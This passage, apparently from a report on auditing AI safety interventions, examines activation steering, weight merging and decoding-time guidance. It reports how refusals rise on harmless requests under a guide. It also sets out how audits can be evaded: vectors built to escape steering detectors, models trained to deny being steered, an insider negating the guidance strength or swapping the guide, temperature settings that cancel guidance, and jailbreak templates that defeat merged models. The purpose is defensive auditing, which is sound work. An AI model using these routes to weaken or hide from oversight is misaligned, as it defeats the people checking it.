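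Russinovich gave an attacker the exact vector and strength, along with the ability to compute how each change to the text would affect the defended model. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. The sample was small, and the attack method may not have been the best available. Still, the result suggests that a provider could show such a vector to an auditor, or even publish it, without helping attackers much, whereas a secret string that unlocks an unfiltered mode loses all its protection once it leaks.

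CounterSteer would also be difficult for an outsider to detect. When a conversation contains no tool results, the software has nothing to edit, so the model's output is byte-for-byte identical to the unprotected model's, and nobody could tell from ordinary chat whether the safeguard was on.

### Asking the model whether it is being steered

If a model could detect when someone was altering its activations, an auditor might be able to check for steering by asking it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tried to train seven models to do this. They injected vectors for concepts such as "London" and taught the models to report whether there had been an injection and what it was about. The training included clean examples and random noise, so that a model couldn't succeed by always reporting an injection.

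Before training, none of the seven models detected more than about 8% of injections. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts not used in training and named the right concept in 71.2%. It had no false positives on clean inputs. Llama 3 8B detected 43.3%.

An ordinary model's denial that it is being steered is therefore almost useless as audit evidence. A trained model's report of steering is more useful, but only for vectors like those in its training. Detection rates stayed high for several extraction methods that produced vectors in directions similar to the training vectors, but fell to between 1% and 9% for three methods that did not. A provider could therefore avoid detection, perhaps unintentionally, by making its vectors with a different method. The absence of false alarms is also not fully reliable, because a further test on Gemma 2 9B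 that varied the injection location produced them in 4 to 6% of cases.

Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. An auditor might easily take that fluency as a sign that the model was working normally.

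The training also damaged the models. Even without steering, Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, though a weaker version of the training preserved the ability to detect steering and recovered some of the loss. Few providers would want to serve such a model to the public, and a separate copy kept for audits would not be the model that users talk to. The provider also controls the training, and could just as easily train a model to deny being steered.

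Some models show signs of steering without any special training. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an unrelated feature. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, which the researchers call endogenous steering resistance. It improved Llama's answer in 3.8% of nearly 4,900 trials, and improved the answer in under 1% of trials for each of the four smaller models. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model restarted its answer.

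A sudden restart seems to be mostly a reaction to odd text, whatever produced it, so it is weaker evidence of steering than it first appears. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did.

An auditor can learn even less from the lack of a restart, because about 96% of the steered answers contained no successful one. These vectors were also strong enough to pull a probability lesson towards body positions. A vector that made a model slightly favour one company's products would give the model much less to react to. An auditor who wants evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself has to use measurements of the activations, such as the fingerprints a provider might record as part of a proof.

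### Switching the vector off

Removing a steering vector restores the earlier model exactly in a new conversation if the vector was kept outside the weights, though a provider can also write one into them. In a conversation already under way, steering leaves two things behind after the vector is removed.

The first is the cache. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for every new token, the software stores some of the numbers that each layer's attention parts computed for earlier tokens. If the vector was on at the time, these numbers reflect it, and every later token draws on them. CounterSteer depends on this, because it edits the tool results once, as the model reads them, and never changes the tokens the model writes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers a model entirely by changing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt. So a provider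 that switches off a vector halfway through a conversation has to discard the cache and process the text again. If it reuses cached text across conversations to save money, it has to clear that too, or the old setting could affect users who arrive after the vector is removed.

The second is the text the model wrote under steering, which stays in the conversation just as text written under a system prompt does after the prompt is deleted. McKenzie and colleagues' experiment with off-topic answers gives some idea of how long the influence might last. The unsteered model openly corrected itself in at most 13.5% of cases, though it may have returned to the subject without comment in others, which their method did not count.

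Even in a new conversation, an outsider would have trouble confirming from the model's behaviour that a provider had removed a steering vector. Russinovich ran the same attacks on GLM-4.5-Air twice, with no safeguard and with random sampling switched off. The attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time in one run and 18.3% in the other. If an auditor saw a four-point change after a provider announced that it had removed a vector, the change would not show that the provider had done so.

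## What does mixing the weights of two models leave for an auditor to inspect?

With weight interpolation, the provider saves the mixed weights as an ordinary model file and serves it as usual. An auditor with access therefore has a fixed file to examine, but nothing in it shows that the weights are a mix or what went into it.

The ratio $\lambda$ is model B's share of the mix, so at $\lambda = 0.3$ every mixed weight is 70% of its value in model A plus 30% of its value in model B.

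### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually ruins both, because different neurons can do the same job in each network. For example, a network can return whatever number it receives using two neurons, one with weights of +1 that handles positive numbers and one with weights of −1 that handles negative numbers. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output. But if the original and swapped versions are averaged, each +1 is averaged with a −1, so all the weights become zero and the network returns 0 for any input.

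Fine-tunes of one model avoid this problem because they start with the same arrangement of neurons and don't move far from it. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) relies on linear mode connectivity, the property that models on the straight line between two such fine-tunes still perform well. The property fails for models trained from scratch. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, though Rame and colleagues judged such methods moderately successful.

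Mixing can work even when the weights of the two fine-tuned models differ substantially. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, successfully mixed two versions of Qwen3, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. The difference between the 4-billion-parameter versions was 7.9% of the overall size of the weights, compared with about 0.6% in two successful earlier mixes of other models.

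*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) formalises the common-ancestor condition as a proposition that a mix's loss exceeds its worse parent's by at most a small amount. But loss is an average over a lot of text, so a model could keep a low loss while losing a rare but important behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

### Choosing the balance after training

*Rewarded soups* was the first full statement of weight mixing as a way to serve differing human preferences. A developer who trains a model on several rewards at once has to fix their proportions beforehand, and changing them requires another training run. Rame and colleagues instead trained one copy of a model on each reward and chose the proportions afterwards by mixing the copies' weights.

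In one experiment they trained two copies of LLaMA-7b to summarise news, one with a reward for completeness and the other with a reward for factual accuracy. Moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traced a curve of trade-offs between the two. For the method to be worthwhile, each reward $R$ should satisfy

$$R(\theta_\lambda) \geq (1-\lambda)\,R(\theta_A) + \lambda\,R(\theta_B)$$

so that a mix does at least as well as a proportional compromise between its parents. It did. The curve was also about as good as the one from many separate training runs on blended rewards. On a measure of the distance from an ideal result, where lower is better, mixing scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. On a second set of summaries, of Reddit posts, mixing was slightly ahead (1.176 against 1.186).

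According to the paper, choosing the balance after training allows "better-informed trade-offs, improved transparency and increased fairness". This claim has some merit. When engineers fix the proportions before training, outsiders see only one finished model. With a mix, the company can publish $\lambda$ along with the whole curve, and people can argue about whether 0.3 is the right choice.

But the transparency claim rests on argument, and none of the experiments tested it. The curves plot scores from the same reward models that guided the training, so they show how $\lambda$ affects those two scores but little about anything else the parents learned. Rame and colleagues warn that reward models can be unreliable and that a model in training can exploit their flaws.

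### Adding and subtracting behaviours

*Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2023) describes the same operation in terms of differences. Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$. Adding $\tau$ to a model improves it at the task, subtracting $\tau$ suppresses what the fine-tuning taught, and adding several task vectors combines skills. Adding a scaled task vector to the original model is the same as interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights, since $\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\tau = (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\theta_{\text{tuned}}$.

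The new notation makes it natural to try values of $\lambda$ above 1, which exaggerate the fine-tuning. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found this destructive. One model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 75.4% at $\lambda = 1.1$ to 10.3% at $\lambda = 2.0$.

A single task vector mixes the intended behaviour with everything else in the training examples, such as their format and subject. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, deal with this by fine-tuning twice. To get a direction for sycophancy, for example, they have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for flattery, and again under one that asks for the opposite. They remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy on each set of answers. The difference between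 the copies,

$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

is the direction, and adding a multiple of $w$ to a model's weights pushes it towards the behaviour. Subtracting it pushes the model away. This is the recipe for a steering vector, applied to weights instead of activations.

Fierro and Roger compared activation steering and weight steering on questions unlike those used to make the directions. Activation steering was surprisingly weak at reducing sycophancy, whereas weight steering changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When they steered models towards "evil" behaviour, weight steering carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethics. Activation steering also more often produced written reasoning that didn't match the model's final answer.

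A third experiment tested ways to preserve refusals in a model trained never to refuse school mathematics problems. The test questions were harmful requests phrased like such problems. Weight steering preserved the refusals, but activation steering with the same refusal examples did not. Adding those examples to the training data also generalised surprisingly far, so weight steering isn't obviously necessary here. The comparison covers one kind of activation steering on fairly simple tasks, and side effects were checked only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

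For an auditor, the more interesting use of $w$ is to monitor training. Some models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured how similar in direction the weight changes from various fine-tuning runs were to an "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, this measurement distinguished the runs that used data known to cause emergent misalignment. An auditor could use it without having to find a question that makes the model misbehave.

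They call this evidence preliminary, and the method produces a single number that may be unreliable. A high score would justify further testing, but a low one would not rule out misbehaviour, since the direction comes from kinds that people already know how to demonstrate. The auditor also needs the weights from before and after training.

### What a fingerprint can confirm

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in model A and 2.0 in model B. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the mix contains

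$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 1.3$$

The merged weight of 1.3 isn't enough to recover the original 1.0, because countless pairs of weights, such as 0.4 and 3.4, would give the same result. Someone who also kept model B and $\lambda$ can calculate the original as $(1.3 - 0.3 \times 2.0)/0.7 = 1.0$.

In practice, rounding usually prevents even this recovery from being exact. Many models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which near 1.3 can represent only multiples of 1/128. The file would contain 1.296875, so the same calculation would give about 0.9955, which the format rounds to 0.9961. With such errors across billions of weights, the rebuilt model is close to A but not identical to it. A provider that wants to reverse the change exactly has to keep A's file.

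A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from every bit of a file. Changing any bit gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. If a provider publishes $\lambda$ and the fingerprints of both parents and the mix, the auditor still needs the parents' files, because the fingerprints don't contain the weights. The auditor can then confirm that the files are the right ones, repeat the mixing and check that the result has the published fingerprint. A match shows that the file is exactly the stated mix, with no further training or hidden edits afterwards.

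Anyone can repeat a mix when the parent models are public. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) mixed two open-weight models with 671 billion parameters each, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and its reasoning model R1. Their program processed the files one block of weights at a time, 91,991 blocks in all, and saved the result in the same format. Mixing requires no training and, as Hu and colleagues point out, no graphics processors, so repeating it takes little computing power by the standards of AI auditing.

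However, the auditor has to round the same way as the provider. With weights of 3.0 and 2.0 at $\lambda = 0.3$, the exact answer is 2.7. Rounding to bfloat16 once, at the end, gives 2.703125, while rounding after every step gives 2.6875. Either result is harmless, but one such difference anywhere in the file changes the whole fingerprint, and an honest provider would appear to have lied. The published recipe should therefore include the mixing program and its number formats.

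An auditor who has the mixed file and both parents can use a less strict test. The weights in the first example give $(1.3 - 1.0)/(2.0 - 1.0) = 0.3$, which is $\lambda$. Every weight should give nearly the same ratio wherever the parents clearly differ. If one block of weights gives a different ratio, someone has either edited it or mixed it in another proportion.

A mix can legitimately use different proportions for different parts of a model. *GRIP* (2026) learns 74 separate ratios for Qwen3-4B: 36 for attention, 36 for the feed-forward parts and two for the remaining weights. A provider that announced only "$\lambda = 0.3$" for a mix like this would leave out the other 73. The feed-forward ratios had a large effect on accuracy and answer length, while the attention ratios had very little. R1T Chimera, the best-known model that Klagges and colleagues built, has no overall $\lambda$, because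 it takes one group of weights entirely from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It was in public use by late May 2025, when it was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting platform.

A fingerprint of the mix alone is much less useful. An auditor can use it to confirm that today's file is the one somebody tested last month, but not to learn how the model behaves, because changing one unimportant weight and retraining the whole model both produce a new fingerprint that looks equally random. None of these checks shows that the server was running the file when it answered a user, which would require a proof about the computation itself.

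### Does behaviour change smoothly with λ?

If behaviour changed in proportion to $\lambda$, an auditor could test a few mixes and estimate the rest. *MI-Distillation* (2026) offers some support for this. As the mix moved from a reasoning model to an ordinary one, the written reasoning changed gradually, and neighbouring values of $\lambda$ produced similar texts.

Particular behaviours can still appear abruptly. In the DeepSeek mixes, general ability mostly improved gradually as R1's share rose, but the models began to produce the tag that ends R1's written reasoning quite suddenly, at a share of about 0.504. If a record rounded the share to "0.5", an auditor could not tell from it whether the running model was one that produced the tag.

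Lan and colleagues found a similar jump in the Qwen3 mixes, mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, but where it occurred depended on the test's difficulty. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose mainly between 0.60 and 0.63. On a harder competition, significant improvement started only around 0.69. An auditor who located the jump with one test would therefore be wrong about where it occurs on another.

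Mixing the weights of two models can sharply change safety while the usual quality measures barely change. Hu and colleagues mixed Gemma-3-12B's chat version with its base model, because chat training makes models overconfident and mixing some of the base model back in reduces this. They used a slightly curved path between the two sets of weights, but straight-line mixes gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and confidence. The table gives scores in percent. ToxiGen tests for toxic language about social groups, and a higher score is safer.

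| Share of chat model | Safety (ToxiGen) | Instruction-following | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 41.4 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 |

Adding 10% of the base model cut the safety score by 28 points. Instruction-following fell by less than one point and the knowledge score rose, so a provider that checked only those two would have thought the mix was an improvement. Qwen2.5-7B similarly lost 25 points on ToxiGen. The researchers tested no mixes with between 0% and 10% of the base model, so the score could fall steadily over that range or drop suddenly within it. The fall was also limited to one kind of safety, as scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed across the mixes tested.

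### What tests of the parents can miss

Averaging two models' weights equally doesn't give both models equal influence on the result. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model for safety. One learned to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreak prompts. The first graded 77.0% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of attacks. Their equal average still refused 81.1% of attacks but graded only 12.7% of requests correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

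The refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as the grading training had, so it dominated the average. This may not fully explain the failure, because cutting the refusal data to the size of the grading data did not restore the model's ability to grade. Summary statistics of the weights also did not show the damage. An auditor who tested the two parent models separately would have had reason to think the mixed model could do both jobs.

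Mixing two models can remove the warning signs of a problem while some of the problem remains. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) mixed models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice with harmless fine-tunes. They combined only the low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons to the weights, and scaled the harmless adapter to match the other in size. In an equal mix, about 1% of the broad misalignment remained. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, the medical version of Qwen2.5-14B kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. An auditor who asked only general questions might well have passed that model.

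By contrast, mixing the medical model with the financial one, which shared its fault, preserved 83–96% of the broad misalignment at every ratio tested. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the mix only if the other components share the behaviour being audited. Auditors will rarely know that in advance, so they have to test the mix itself. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends adversarial testing of merged models.

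A fixed list of harmful requests is not enough to audit such a mix. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 mixes, each combining one of three chat models with either a mathematics fine-tune or an "uncensored" fine-tune whose refusals had been removed. As the uncensored fine-tune's share grew, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on fixed prompts rose steadily from 20% to 61%. The mathematics fine-tune appeared to make Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B safer, but this was mostly due to an error in scoring requests for copyrighted text. Both fine-tunes made Mistral-7B, which was already weakly protected, less safe.

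The mathematics mixes of Qwen and Llama looked equally safe on the fixed prompts, but attacks using a small set of public jailbreak templates succeeded 66–76% of the time on Qwen and 22–24% on Llama. A mix based on Gemma-2-9B failed 2% of the time on the fixed prompts and 60% under the templates. Gemma had failed 64% of the time under the templates before any mixing, so the mix had inherited the weakness, and the fixed prompts had not revealed it in either model.

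Ma and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights that would let an auditor screen a parent before mixing. They estimated which directions in a model's weights produce its refusals and measured how much of each task vector lay along them. The share was about 99% for the uncensored fine-tunes and about 0.1% for mathematics. But the high figure is partly circular, because the estimate came from a model uncensored by the same method. A model uncensored by ordinary training also had a share of about 0.1%, yet mixing it in raised Qwen's attack success rate on fixed prompts from 20% to 47%. So a low share doesn't show that a parent is safe.

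### Who can change the ratio

A user of a hosted service can't change $\lambda$ by typing, because the provider fixed the weights before the conversation began. In this respect a mix resembles a steering vector more than a system prompt. The user can still try to talk the mixed model out of its refusals, as the attacks on Qwen and Gemma show.

Anyone who has downloaded both parent models can mix them in any ratio. Hu and colleagues argue that this adds no risk when the base model is already public, because a mix should be at least as safe as the base, but all their Qwen mixes scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. A more serious objection is that the safety score doesn't measure how useful the model is to someone with bad intentions. The Gemma mix with 10% of the base model had lost much of its protection against toxic language but followed instructions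 almost four times as often as the base model.

An employee who wants to change $\lambda$ on a live service has to build a new model file and get the servers to load it. This is harder to do unnoticed than editing a line of a system prompt, as long as the servers check the file's fingerprint every time they load it. Someone outside the team that runs the servers should keep the reference fingerprint, so that the employee can't replace it too.

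## How visible is guidance applied while the model picks its words?

A provider that mixes two models' weights has to build a new file whenever it wants a different balance. It can avoid this by running both models on the same text and mixing their outputs at every word. The balance is then a number in the serving software, which the provider can change for each user or even mid-sentence.

This is one form of decoding-time guidance, which changes only the logits or how the software picks a token from them, not the model's weights or activations.

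### What changes the scores

The simplest source of guidance is a rule. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes software that sets the logits of invalid tokens to minus infinity so they can never appear. The common "red-green" watermark is a gentler rule. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* that the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, then adds a fixed amount to those tokens' logits. Anyone with the key can later recognise the text because it contains unusually many of the selected tokens.

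A reward model, which scores text for qualities such as helpfulness or safety, can also act as the guide. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{\leq t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for the token $y_t$, $r$ is the reward for the text with that token added, and $w$ sets how much the reward counts.

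The guide can also be a second language model, even one much smaller than the model it steers. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a guide with 1.5 billion parameters to reduce invented details in the answers of image-reading models with up to 27.5 billion parameters. Training the guide took 0.4 hours.

### One number for the strength of alignment

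Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, worked out what a mixture of two models' outputs amounts to. Alignment training usually rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for straying from the model it started as, called the reference. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For a prompt $x$, the ideal result of this training gives each complete answer $y$ the probability

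$$\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger alignment, but finding the best value normally requires training several models. Suppose a provider has trained one model with $\beta$ and wants to know how a model trained with $\beta/\lambda$ would behave. The exponential in the formula becomes $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, which is $\exp(r/\beta)$ raised to the power $\lambda$. The first formula also shows that $\exp(r/\beta)$ is proportional to $\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this removes the reward:

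$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

The provider therefore needs only the reference and the aligned model. However, turning these weights into probabilities would mean adding them up over every possible answer, which no computer can do. Liu and colleagues instead apply the formula to one token at a time. In terms of the two models' logits, $h_{\text{aligned}}$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$, the probabilities of the next token are then

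$$\text{softmax}\left[\lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Suppose the next word can only be a safe one or an unsafe one. The reference model gives the safe word a probability of 0.5, and the aligned model gives it 0.9. At $\lambda = 2$, the safe word's weight is $0.5 \times (0.9/0.5)^2 = 1.62$ and the unsafe word's is $0.5 \times (0.1/0.5)^2 = 0.02$, so the safe word's probability is $1.62/1.64$, or 0.988.

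| λ | Weight of safe word | Weight of unsafe word | Probability of safe word | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.278 | 2.500 | 0.10 | Alignment reversed |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | Reference model alone |
| 0.5 | 0.671 | 0.224 | 0.75 | Partial alignment |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.90 | Aligned model alone |
| 2 | 1.620 | 0.020 | 0.988 | Alignment exaggerated |

Liu and colleagues report results for zero and positive values, but the formula also accepts negative ones. A negative value makes the software avoid whatever the aligned model favours, so a better-aligned model produces a worse result. If the aligned model gave the safe word a probability of 0.99, reversing the sign would reduce it to 0.01.

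The token-level formula is exact at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, where it reproduces one of the models. At other values it is an approximation, because it doesn't account for how each word affects the choices that follow. For example, suppose both models give the opening words A and B of a two-word answer equal probability. If the first word is A, the second is the choice in the table. If it is B, both models give the same probabilities for the second word. At $\lambda = 2$, the formula for complete answers gives A a probability of 62%, because A can lead to the answer with the highest reward. The token-level formula leaves A at 50%, because both models give the first word the same probabilities. The derivation also assumes that training reached its ideal result, which real training only approximates.

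The approximation worked well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained separate models at several strengths to summarise Reddit posts, and the mixtures performed similarly, even at values of $\lambda$ above 1. Very high values caused problems, however. When the task was to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, the model invented points at a low $\lambda$, kept to the list at 2, and copied the arguments word for word and lost coherence at 5. Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed. Mixing their weights instead avoids this, but performed worse.

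### Guiding only some of the words

Several recent methods use the guide for only some tokens, partly to save computing power and partly because intervening at every token can make answers worse. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, decide when to intervene using entropy, which is high when several tokens have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. A model trained to predict the final reward adjusts the probabilities of the leading candidates only when entropy exceeds a threshold.

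For nearly every model tested, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens worked best. Steering more tokens didn't improve results further and sometimes made them worse. With 20–40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 models without chat training matched or beat the official chat versions on most of the tests. The best uncertainty threshold was about the same for every goal, but the share of tokens above it varied. Harmful requests produced more uncertainty, so the guide intervened more often on those.

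*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at the guide's confidence instead. The guide has only 4 million parameters and accepts or rejects tokens that a much larger model proposes. Its decision was close to a coin toss on most tokens, so the software lets it intervene only when its confidence is high and the proposed token is a fairly rare word. This skips about half of the steps.

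They report that selective guidance improved "safety preference" by up to 15.6% over constant guidance. But that score combines helpfulness with harmlessness. In the comparison that produced the 15.6% figure, helpfulness rose by 36.2 points while harmlessness fell by 5.5. Harmlessness fell in eight of the nine comparisons on Mistral models, though it mostly improved on Llama models. A provider that switched to selective guidance because of the combined score could make its service less safe.

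A high rate of intervention by the guide is a useful warning of poor performance. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested combinations of nine models and found that performance was generally worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. A poor suggestion leaves the main model in an unfamiliar position, where it is uncertain again and triggers another intervention. Reducing the rate does not fix the guide, however. Capping it at 15% made the difficult combinations worse, because the cap discarded good suggestions along with bad ones. By comparison, *Nudging* (2024), an early method of this kind, affected about 10% of tokens.

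Gates based on the main model's uncertainty can also miss harmful text. A model trained for a specialised field may write such text with high confidence, in which case the gate never opens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects on what follows.

### Guides from another model family

Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens, so their logits don't correspond. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) addresses this by converting the guide's 50 most likely tokens to text and encoding that text with the main model's tokenizer. It then mixes the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens of three candidate answers. A small judge model then picks the safest candidate, and the main model finishes it alone.

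With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the guide, the average refusal rate across five models rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, three guided steps were enough to raise refusals from 17.5% to 92.7%. The guide's tendency to refuse harmless requests carried over too. On XSTest, used here to measure such refusals, Llama's rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. One mathematics model needed 20 guided steps, because with six it opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

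A borrowed guide can also cause failures unrelated to safety. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) applied their own earlier method to Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral. The guides often overrode the token Mathstral uses to end an answer, so it kept writing after it had solved the problem. The table gives percentages from a school mathematics test. An answer counts as buried if the correct number appears but is not the final one.

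| Guide | Answers that ran past a stop token | Buried answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 11.5 | 79.0 |
| Ministral-8B (same family) | 23.7 | 16.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 16.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 | 16.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 61.3 | 27.7 |

The mixing rule is the same for the Qwen and Llama guides, and both overrode the stop token almost every time, yet one cut accuracy by 3 points and the other by 51. The main limit on the transparency of decoding-time guidance is that a person can read the formula and understand $\lambda$ at once, but the guide is a second black box that needs testing together with the model it steers. Gan, Li and Luo's solution was to use the guide to supply a steering vector instead of mixing outputs.

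### Finding the words that the guide changed

A log that identifies both models and $\lambda$ describes the setting for every token when guidance is constant, but an auditor could not tell from the same log whether selective guidance influenced a particular answer. Zhu and colleagues' method makes this harder because its threshold depends on the average score of the most recent tokens, so the same score could trigger an intervention in one paragraph and not in the next.

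A useful log would therefore record one bit per token, showing whether the gate opened. Saving both models' full probabilities would take far more space, roughly 400 megabytes for a 500-token answer with a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-120b's. An auditor who has both models and the tokens doesn't need the saved probabilities, because they can run the models over the finished text and see how each would have scored every token. This is an advantage over a system prompt, whose influence on a single token is hard to isolate.

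An auditor without access to the models has only the text, but can sometimes use it to detect a change to the logits. Gloaguen and colleagues showed this for watermarks without having the secret key. To test for red-green watermarks, they repeatedly asked the model to complete a sentence with one of four fruits, varying the few tokens just before the choice. Any preference an ordinary model has for one fruit depends little on those tokens, whereas a watermarked model's preference can change sharply with them.

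The test works because its designers knew what pattern to look for. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that designers often intend watermarks to be detectable from a single text, at least by someone with the key. A guide model isn't designed to be detected. The words it favours depend on the conversation, and under selective guidance most words may come from the main model alone. An auditor who averaged over thousands of ordinary sentences would then mainly measure the unguided model. It is more promising to examine the opening words of answers to borderline requests, especially with a method like that of Chawla and colleagues, which guides only the opening.

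Slow answers are another possible clue. In the tests by Gan, Li and Luo, their output-mixing method took 2.8 times as long as the main model alone, and *Nudging* took 7.0 times as long. But a busy server can also slow answers, and a provider could hide the delay with faster hardware.

Anthropic's own staff took weeks to find an obvious fault at this stage in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three technical failures that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September that year. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. A small, deliberate change in favour of one political party or product would be much harder to notice.

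### What users and insiders can reach

A user can't change $\lambda$ or switch off the guide by typing. But the guide reads the same conversation as the main model, so a cleverly worded prompt can get past both. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, Chawla and colleagues' guided models refused an average of only 21.0% of requests, 1.5 points more than without the guide. The finance model's refusal rate fell by 9.5 points with the guide. These figures count only stock refusal phrases, so they can miss other refusals, but the benchmark's own judge still passed only 31.4% of the answers.

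Users have more influence if the service lets them adjust the sampling. The most common control is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. In the worked example, the aligned model gives the safe word odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces these to 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The provider would get exactly the same result by halving $\lambda$, but only because the reference was evenly split. A user could therefore weaken the guidance without knowing that it exists. A control that let users add to the scores of individual tokens could cancel it entirely.

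Anthropic has been removing such controls. Its 2025 migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set only one of temperature and top_p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, because Anthropic no longer accepted both. Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists as launched on April 16, 2026, supports neither. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, values developers send for these settings have no effect.

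Removing these controls prevents one way of bypassing guidance, but it also takes a tool away from outside auditors. At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score, which makes two runs much easier to compare. If a service ignores an auditor's request for temperature 0, the auditor could easily mistake ordinary random variation for a change in the setting.

An insider could weaken the guidance with any of several small changes. Adding a minus sign to $\lambda$ reverses the alignment, though a colleague who reads the configuration has a fair chance of noticing. Raising the threshold until the gate never opens is harder to spot, because the guide and $\lambda$ remain in place and look correct. A log of how often the guide intervened would show the rate dropping to zero. The insider could also replace the guide. When Chawla and colleagues swapped their guide for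 a version of the same size without alignment training and left every other setting unchanged, refusals fell by about 25 points. The servers should therefore check the guide's fingerprint as well as the main model's.

### Removing the guide and replaying an answer

Switching off the guide restores the original model exactly, although guided words remain in existing conversations. The cache is less of a problem than with a steering vector, because it holds the same values the main model would have computed for that text without the guide. But if the guide provided most of the safety, as it did for several of Chawla and colleagues' models, the original model will answer many requests that the service used to refuse.

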